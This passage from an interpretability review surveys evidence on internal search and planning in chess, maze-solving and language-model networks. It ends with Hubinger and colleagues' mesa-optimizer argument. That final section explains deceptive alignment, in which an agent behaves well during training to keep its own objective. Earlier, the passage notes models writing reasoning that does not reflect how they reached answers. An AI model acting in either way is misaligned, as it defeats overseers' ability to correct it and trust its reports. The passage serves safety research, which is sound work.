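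But the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The figure for the original collection is 47%. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the single link mattered less than cutting the rest of the head. Erik Jenner, the paper's first author, told Daniel Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that some puzzles showed practically no effect. We can't tell from these results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

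### One line or several

In this research, look-ahead means that the network represents a move it is likely to make later and uses that representation to choose its present move. Search also requires comparing options. Jenner and colleagues say they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

Jenner described to Filan two algorithms that would fit the results. In one, the network starts from an attractive future checkmate and picks a move that prepares for it. In the other, it considers several possible moves, works out a good follow-up for each, and uses the follow-ups to evaluate the moves. Only the second is search as defined here. Jenner said the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

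Jenner's team came closer to testing whether the network compares alternatives in a few positions they set up, where either of two first moves would start a similar mating sequence. When they disabled one option, the network still evaluated the position as winning. Disabling both lowered the evaluation by more than the separate effects would suggest. Jenner saw a kind of "logical 'or' or maximum structure" in this. The result is the most direct sign of comparison in the network, but the team never published it or extended it to many puzzles, and it concerns how the network evaluates a position rather than how it chooses a move.

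Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the network compares two lines of play, on a larger scale. From more than four million puzzles, the study selected about 600 in which the network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, each with its own likely reply and follow-up. Disturbing the activations at the landing square of one line's follow-up often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 carried information back from later moves to earlier ones within each line separately.

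The rise is weaker evidence than it seems because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the probability of the others. The experiment suggests that each follow-up supports its own first move, but the network may compare the moves only in the last step, when it turns scores into probabilities. Even this would count as a narrow search if the follow-ups really represent predicted consequences. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per group, and in at least half the puzzles the network noticeably favoured one line from the start.

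A newer Leela network shows a similar separation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* splits the network's computation into features that respond to recognisable patterns, and traces which features affect each candidate move. The paper reports that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel, which is consistent with an output stage that scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on. But a network that scored every move by heuristics could also have parallel pathways.

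### Recognising a tactic

The network might recognise the whole combination as a pattern, without working out what happens after the knight moves. A strong player can recognise "sacrifice the knight, force the pawn to capture, give mate with the rook" as a single motif. If the network had learned such motifs, h4 would affect the output and a probe could find it, because h4 would be part of the pattern.

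A simple version of this explanation, in which h4 is just an important square, doesn't easily explain the patching results. Jenner pointed out that the square where the follow-up move lands had a larger average effect than whichever other square mattered most in each position. The results for individual pieces are also hard to explain this way, because they depend on where the piece could go from its future square.

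A large store of detailed motifs is much harder to rule out. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences between the groups. L12H12 responds most strongly when the reply captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere, as in a typical sacrifice. It responds less when all three landing squares differ, and hardly at all when the follow-up lands on the same square as the reply. It also matters more in lines that lead to checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. A general procedure for following a line of play wouldn't obviously need these distinctions.

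But the mechanism is more general than a list of memorised positions. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at the start of a line, two moves later or four moves later. In most groups of longer puzzles, Cruz also found effects from the landing square of the player's next move after that, the fifth counting both sides' moves. The seventh move had only a small effect, and a probe could read it only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

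The features in the newer network make the pattern explanation more plausible. One feature near the start of the network tends to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate on the next move. This description fit 67% of the activations the researchers checked. Information about a future move can therefore appear before the network has had much opportunity to follow a line of play.

A stronger test would replace the follow-up stored in the network with a different one and check whether the first move changes to suit it. Bush and colleagues did something like this in Sokoban, where they changed part of the network's planned route and it took the new route. Jenner told Filan that his team had no comparable result for Leela. Subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often made it play worse, but so did other changes to the activations. The chess experiments show that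 the network needs the information about the follow-up, but they don't show that researchers can rewrite that information.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues examined what the network would play if its computation ended early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the activations to the normal output stage. This method, called the logit lens, gives move probabilities for every layer. The table follows three moves in a puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice. Layers are numbered 0 to 14.

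| Move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight sacrifice (correct) | 27% | 19% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen check | 23% | 49% | 3% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 3% | 9% | 52% | 10% | 0.2% |

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran their detailed experiments on only one network.

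An early layer could pick the right move by luck or because it favours checks and captures, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up move's landing square was again unusually influential, and a probe could identify the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link in head L12H12 had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other links together.

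So the network still represents and uses the follow-up in these puzzles, but look-ahead may not be the only reason it ranks the correct move first. Among puzzles that showed clear signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still led at layer 13, cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9%. In the rest, the move kept its lead, either because the same information travelled by other routes or because heuristics also favoured it.

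The correct move tends to be lost late. After the final attention sublayer, 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved. Only one feed-forward sublayer remains before the output stage, and it processes each square separately, so whatever displaces the correct move there must use information that has already reached the individual squares.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured how each layer's probabilities favour moves that affect king safety and threats, using formulas from an older version of Stockfish, and found a shift towards caution in the late layers. They then changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more and failed 129 it had previously solved.

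Random changes of the same kind helped much less, so caution probably contributes to the errors. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the separate set of puzzles that it had solved at no layer, so steering must do more than recover solutions that an earlier layer had already found. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so pushing the network towards attack will often help whether or not an earlier layer has worked out the line.

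The newer Leela network can also be too cautious. In one position, it gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* attributes the error to features that put too much weight on defence.

Training could have favored caution, since its target was the search's visit counts rather than the solutions to puzzles. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The network therefore failed to predict the search's conclusion in these positions, even though an earlier layer had often come closer. The researchers think such positions probably never occurred in training, and the network applied a preference that usually works well.

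### Two influences on one move

The forgotten puzzles suggest that a network can both search and run heuristics. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the link in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%. Look-ahead was supporting the correct move while something else in the network favoured another. Both influences are present in the same forward pass, and experimenters can change them separately.

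The evidence establishes that the network uses look-ahead alongside heuristics, but look-ahead is less than search. The look-ahead may itself consist of learned motifs, in which case two kinds of heuristic are competing. Either way, a single label for the whole network would hide that the move depends on the follow-up in some positions and on caution in others.

This also limits what we can infer from the network's play, since the network may have represented a mate in two even if it doesn't play it. A causal abstraction that matched only the look-ahead pathway would incorrectly predict the network's move in a forgotten puzzle. To predict the move, we also need to know how strongly that pathway affects the last layers' output relative to other signals.

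Those last layers make the network a stronger player overall. In the researchers' tournament, the network had a rating of 1670 when its computation ended at layer 13 and 2268 with the final layer included. In the full program, a tree search that used the layer 13 probabilities needed less computation to solve the forgotten puzzles, but did worse on the puzzles that the complete network already solved.

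## Evidence from maze-solving networks

Researchers know several correct ways to solve a maze, so they can compare a network with each of them. They can also test how the network responds when they move the goal, add a loop or enlarge the maze. Many of these experiments use mazes without loops, in which exactly one route connects any two squares. Every correct method gives the same route in such a maze, so researchers have to examine the network's activations or mistakes to learn which method it uses.

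### An agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained with rewards to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the two routes part at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the parting square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the parting square to the cheese. A planner that compared routes by length would not need the last of these, because walls can make the route to nearby cheese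 long. But leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and the researchers are cautious about its influence.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, and 11 of them track the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the parting square changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11% of cases, so the channels mainly carry the cheese's location but also influence the move in some other way.

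The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. For each target square, they measured control as the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making the right move at each step of the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, so even the better edit gave loose control.

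The edits worked less well the further the target was from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner, but at every distance they made the agent more likely to reach the target. Mini and colleagues plot per-step probabilities and do not give success rates. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

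None of these results requires a search. In the ring of six cells, the table, the spreading signal and the geometric rule all use the goal's position, so overwriting that position inside a network would redirect the network whichever procedure it ran. The cheese channels provide a goal-direction signal, which is enough for the edits to work. The agent must still get round walls to reach its new destination, so the later layers do more than steer towards a spot of high activation, but the researchers did not trace how those layers choose a route.

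### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, traced how a transformer finds its way through a simpler kind of maze. Each maze is a tree of 16 nodes that starts at a root and splits into at most two branches at each node. The six-layer transformer receives a list of the connections, the goal (always the end of a branch) and the root, and writes out the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

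The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the correct path is root, A, B, C, goal.

| Layer | What the layer does | Node it adds at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each node's parent alongside the node, and copies the goal to the final position | Goal |
| 2 | Looks up the goal's parent | C |
| 3 | Looks up C's parent | B |
| 4 | Looks up B's parent | A |
| 5 | Looks up A's parent | Root |
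| 6 | Stops climbing, because the path has reached the root | None |

The network then outputs A, the node just below the root, as its first step. To test this account, the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the output from another tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the layer supplies only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps.

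This mechanism barely qualifies as search under the definition used here. Going down from the root requires choosing between branches, but every node has only one parent, so going up from the goal requires no choices. The network finds the route without comparing alternatives.

Six layers allow at most five steps of climbing, so for longer paths the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting fragments at positions whose own contents it doesn't use, such as commas, and joins a fragment to the path from the goal if the two overlap. Replacing the stored fragments with ones from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and hardly any on paths of five, but it worsened performance on longer paths. This is closer to search, because the network prepares several partial routes and uses one that fits.

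The last two layers add a heuristic. They favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a child where the branch ends can't lead to a goal several steps away. The rule doesn't depend on where the goal is, so it doesn't separate the right child from the wrong one when both have children. It still helps, because long paths in these small trees tend to have few forks.

A different network may solve a similar task in a different way. *Spectral Journey* (2025) compares its own shortest-path transformer with this one and reports that its network relies on distances between learned representations of the connections, not on one step per layer.

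### Maps inside transformers

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connected squares. They trained linear probes on the activations at a single position, the marker just before the path begins. In the larger of their two main networks, the probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from the second layer. Yet the networks often produced paths that went through walls.

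| Result on 6 by 6 mazes with forks | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Path ends at the target | 99.2% | 94.5% |
| Path never crosses a wall | 84.0% | 37.5% |
| Path is exactly right | 82.4% | 24.2% |

The smaller network had trained only on mazes without forks, which partly explains its errors. The larger one had trained on forks and had an accurate map, but about one in six of its paths still crossed a wall. It was also worse at choosing the first direction (86.7% correct) than at choosing the next step from a random point on the path (98.0%), where it often only had to continue along a corridor. One attention head attends mainly to squares next to the current one, which would suit following a corridor, but the researchers did not intervene on it to check.

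Some of the same researchers later showed that such a map can affect the route. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that each represent one connection between two squares. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the network could plan a route through the wall there. Switching features off to close a connection worked less often.

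As with Othello-GPT's model of the board, a map of the maze isn't evidence of search even if it affects the network's choices, because any method that avoids walls needs to represent where they are. These two studies show what the networks represent about the maze, but not how they use that information to choose a route.

### More repetitions, larger mazes

Some networks can run for longer on harder problems because they repeat the same block of layers. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested two of these, DT-Net and PI-Net, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). Other groups had trained both networks on images of 9 by 9 mazes. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze, including 100 mazes of 99 by 99. PI-Net also did well, but its accuracy declined on mazes larger than 59 by 59.

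This looks like a general algorithm that needs more time for larger mazes, but two small changes to the mazes caused failures that extra repetitions didn't fix. During training, the starting square had always had only one exit. When it had several, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. Adding loops to the maze reduced both networks' accuracy much more.

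DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with loops suggested that it was using dead-end filling. This method blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. A side passage of 20 squares takes 20 rounds to fill, so larger mazes tend to need more rounds. If the maze has no loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead end, so it stays open and appears in the answer. DT-Net's answers contained loops in the same way. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including those where both were wrong.

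The match is not complete, because DT-Net has trouble with a start that has several exits and dead-end filling does not. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net learned the algorithm approximately. Dead-end filling removes what can't be part of the answer and never proposes a route, so, like the sudoku solver that crosses out digits, it isn't search in the sense used here. As far as anyone can tell, then, DT-Net generalized from 9 by 9 mazes to 99 by 99 mazes without comparing any plans.

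The researchers also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Even a few loops in the training data greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at larger mazes. The researchers also couldn't match the networks' outputs to any known algorithm.

### How the training data affects the method

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers graphs with one-way connections and asked for the next node on the way to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps one must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a transformer trained on them did badly on graphs that needed five. Saparov's team then changed the training graphs to remove patterns that a model could use as shortcuts, and made every lookahead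 up to 20 equally common. A six-layer transformer trained on these graphs was almost perfect.

In that transformer, each node's activations hold a set of nodes reachable from it. The layers merge these sets, so if node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the network records that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so this method can search many more steps ahead than one that advances a single step per layer. The researchers found this method in almost all the examples they checked, but not in an untrained network. The sets never list complete routes, but they contain enough information to compare possible next steps, because the goal is in one neighbour's set and not in another's.

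Larger graphs made this method harder to learn, and with eight layers, almost no training runs succeeded on the largest ones. Bigger transformers did not learn the task on 31-node graphs more reliably. Training transformers to write out the steps of a search made the task easier, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. All these transformers were tiny by the standards of language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might learn to search. The failed runs are also weak evidence about the successful ones, in which the researchers could identify the algorithm.

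An inability to represent a solution doesn't fully explain why transformers have difficulty. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that can find paths in trees if it writes out each step. To find the path from root to goal, the transformer works backwards from the goal, then reverses the path.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to a mismatch between the training data and the network's depth. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can compute exactly which nodes in a graph are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm,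 while graphs beyond it push the same network towards a heuristic based on how many direct connections each node has. In the paper's experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training graphs stayed within the limit.

### What a failure rules out

A failure on a new maze counts against a particular description of the network's algorithm. DT-Net's trouble with loops rules out an exact shortest-route search, which would handle them. Dead-end filling would also have trouble with loops, but DT-Net's trouble with several exits counts against exact dead-end filling.

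A network that fails on larger problems may still be searching, because a fixed number of layers limits how far ahead it can look. When Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer on problems with lookaheads of up to 12, it also solved those with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. They found that its layers often merged smaller sets of reachable vertices than they could have, since training had never required more. This is a bounded search, but a network using stored heuristics for short paths might fail at a similar point.

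The two explanations predict different patterns of failure. The success of a bounded search should depend mainly on the distance to the goal, so it should still work in an unfamiliar layout if the goal is near. Heuristics should fail when the local layout is unfamiliar, even at short distances. Testing this requires varying distance and layout separately, instead of only making the maze bigger.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the part of the network that finds the route. One of the transformers that Spies and colleagues studied failed on mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, because it had learned a separate code for each input position and the longer lists of connections ran past the positions it knew. When the researchers instead added a connection by switching on its feature inside the network, the route changed accordingly in 35% of cases. The Sokoban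 network's failure on a 40 by 40 level was similar, since stronger activity was enough for its existing mechanism to solve the level.

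## Evidence from language models

Most of the networks described so far had to do all their computation in their activations. A language model can also write down intermediate steps and read them back, so it might search in its text as well as in its activations.

### Written search and internal planning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it writes down three routes to the airport, estimates how long each would take and rejects two, the model and its text together are searching, and anyone can read the options in the text.

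But the text a model writes may not show how it reached its answer. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model added 36 and 59 using overlapping numerical rules, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one.

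Even an accurate written record doesn't show how the model produced each step, because heuristics could have suggested the routes and estimated the times. So the dispute about internal search is about the model's activations. Most experiments on the activations have looked for a narrow kind of planning that falls short of search, in which the model picks a later word in advance and chooses the words before it to fit.

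### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that appeared many words earlier. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that ends with it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise. To check, they trained a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, for parts of the network and traced which features led to "rabbit". They then changed those features in the original network.

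At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the rhyme sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed the rhyme sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. The planned word also affected the middle of the line, because the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like".

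The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line didn't rhyme, but it still led naturally to "green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only when it was made at the line break.

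The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. This may be because the model doesn't always plan, or because their substitute network lacks features for some words. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common the mechanisms are.

This is good evidence of planning, but weaker evidence of search. Two candidates were active at once, and one took over when the researchers suppressed the other. However, the experiments don't show that the model worked out a line leading to each word before it favoured "rabbit". The word "carrot" in the first line might have been enough to make the model favour "rabbit", which would be a heuristic. A direct test would make it hard to write a line ending in "rabbit", and check whether the model switched to "habit" before it started writing the line.

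### The same task in other networks

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Nainani and colleagues counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a specific later word and suppressing it early removed that word from the output and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where they combined with cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab"). The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

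The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Several tokens before the "1", when the model was predicting a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Across 60 programming tasks, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

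The method could miss some plans because it examines only features that help predict the next token. It also excludes ambiguous cases, such as when a planned word already appears in the prompt. Lindsey's team used a different kind of feature, so part of the contrast with Claude may come from the difference in tools.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an internal representation as planning only if it caused a particular later word or concept ("forward planning") and also caused earlier words that prepare for it ("backward planning"). For instance, after "the capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin". This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

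Their simplest test required planning only one word ahead. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making those features five times stronger greatly improved its choices, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

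The planning features for "accountant" affect the choice of "an" largely through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding the network's other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. It should have stayed about as strong if, as a sceptic could say, activating "accountant" directly promotes "an" because the two words go together.

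Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But with its last word removed, the new second line made the model no more likely to produce the new rhyme than the original second line did. The models mostly wrote the line without preparing for its ending, detected that the end was near, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from earlier in the text. They sometimes planned short phrases, such as "in the night".

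Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They changed the rhyme by taking the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds and adding it at a single token. Gemma2 9B had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before the rhyme already depended on it, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the ending. Every model restored the deleted word's rhyme sound more often than chance.

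### Information a network has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether a probe can read the coming rhyme from a network's activations and whether the network uses that information. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, training probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at different positions. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

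They then used activation patching to find where the network gets the rhyme. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". A patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives success rates for patching all layers at one position, from 100 completions per cell.

| Model | First line's last word patched | Line break patched |
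|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models continued to depend on the last word, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. The completions came from only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is very large.

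Predicting a model's future words from its activations is by itself poor evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later numbers, although the model has no need to plan them.

The same problem limits the evidence that Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) present in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess 60 people's heights in a row, and used the models' activations to predict numbers that came a few tokens later. The predictions fitted better as the sequences went on, which Yan and colleagues interpret as stronger planning. But a model that had settled into a regular pattern would also become more predictable. Each fit also used thousands of activation values but only 69 sequences, which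 makes a close fit easier to obtain.

A network can also hold information that affects its output but isn't a plan. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a way to identify the parts of a network's activations that tend to make it say particular words, now or later. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each item's representation into a small part that the method identified and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part for another item's put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Most of the representation therefore had little influence on the answer.

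The paper also describes the model copying an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The activations showed "nine" and then "seven", neither of which appeared in the text. These are steps in a calculation, and they would be part of a plan only if the model used them to choose words that set up a later word.

### Different tests and different networks

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen all studied Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line made the intended rhyme more likely than chance, which even a slight adjustment could achieve. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, and that push could have hidden a small benefit from better preparation. The claim that the model plans can therefore be true by one standard and false by the other,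 even if everyone agrees about what the network does. Nainani and colleagues' standard is stricter in another way, because a model that had chosen a rhyme sound but no particular word would fail it.

The networks themselves also differ. Ma and Rui applied the same test to every model and got opposite results at the line break for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, although both can complete a rhyme. Using a different technique, Maar and colleagues also found that changes at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, because Gemma2 9B is much smaller than the Llama model.

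These networks do the same task by different mechanisms, and someone who described both as storing the rhyme at the line break would wrongly predict the effect of patching the Llama model. This counts against the claim that labels for a network's internal process are always arbitrary, but it doesn't show that one network searches and the other runs heuristics. A network that keeps attending to "fright" can still choose words that lead to "night", and a network that stores the rhyme at the line break might not use it until the last word. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results don't show how either network chose the words before it.

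None of these criteria for planning requires a network to compare alternatives. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) count considering several possible continuations as part of planning, but say it is still unclear how effectively language models do this. Of the results from these experiments, the two candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku come closest to showing such a comparison.

The evidence also suggests that these models don't have a single planning process that works for any goal. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think models learn to plan one kind of task at a time. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. These findings look more like a collection of learned planning mechanisms than the general-purpose search that johnswentworth described.

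Larger models may differ, since planning increased with size in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the next word. A model trained with rewards for its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

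## Whether the argument about mesa-optimizers needs a fact about search

Sokoban, chess, maze and language networks differ too much for one answer to whether they search internally. The question became important in AI safety because Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training might produce an optimizer with its own objective. Their argument has four steps, and only some require a network to search.

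| Step | What the network must be like |
|---|---|
| 1. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. | It contains a distinct search process. |
| 2. The network's objective may differ from the training objective. | At least one sensible decomposition of it includes an objective. |
| 3. The network may pursue its own objective competently in new situations. | It behaves in a certain way. |
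| 4. The network may behave well in training for strategic reasons. | It compares the long-term results of behaving well and badly. |

The first step requires search by definition, since Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure.

They illustrate the next two with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead. An observer can see this behaviour without dividing the agent into a goal and a way of pursuing it, but needs that division to say that the agent's objective was "reach something red".

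Hubinger and colleagues illustrate strategic behaviour with an agent on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond changes to its weights, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of change to end.

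The agent compares predicted consequences and chooses the second plan because three visits are better than one, so this step of the argument depends most on search. A rule such as "behave well if this looks like training" could produce the same actions without any comparison. But it's not obvious why training would produce that rule, because a rule to behave well everywhere earns the same reward. The comparison could also take place in a language model's written reasoning instead of its activations.

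### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search partly because a search procedure with a short objective can be more compact than the long list of responses it replaces. They imagine training a network on a single long maze. Suppose, for illustration, that the route passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each. Listing the turns takes 5,000 bits, while a Python program that finds a route through any maze might take 250 characters, or 2,000 bits. If training is biased toward short descriptions, it could produce a general maze-solver from one maze.

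A preference for compact models would also affect which objective the model learns. Many objectives fit the training data, and some are probably shorter to specify than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes. People instead care about things like food and pain, which their senses detect directly. Caring about genes would have required an inborn model of DNA. If the preference for compactness makes search more likely, it may also make a wrong objective more likely.

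The argument works only if training favours short programs. Penalties on large weights encourage this, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without them. But Hubinger and colleagues concede that the case is less clear for realistic training than for an imaginary process that looks for the shortest source code. Training improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place. A compact procedure for addition exists, for example, but Nikankin and colleagues found that language models used a collection of numerical rules for arithmetic at every stage of training examined.

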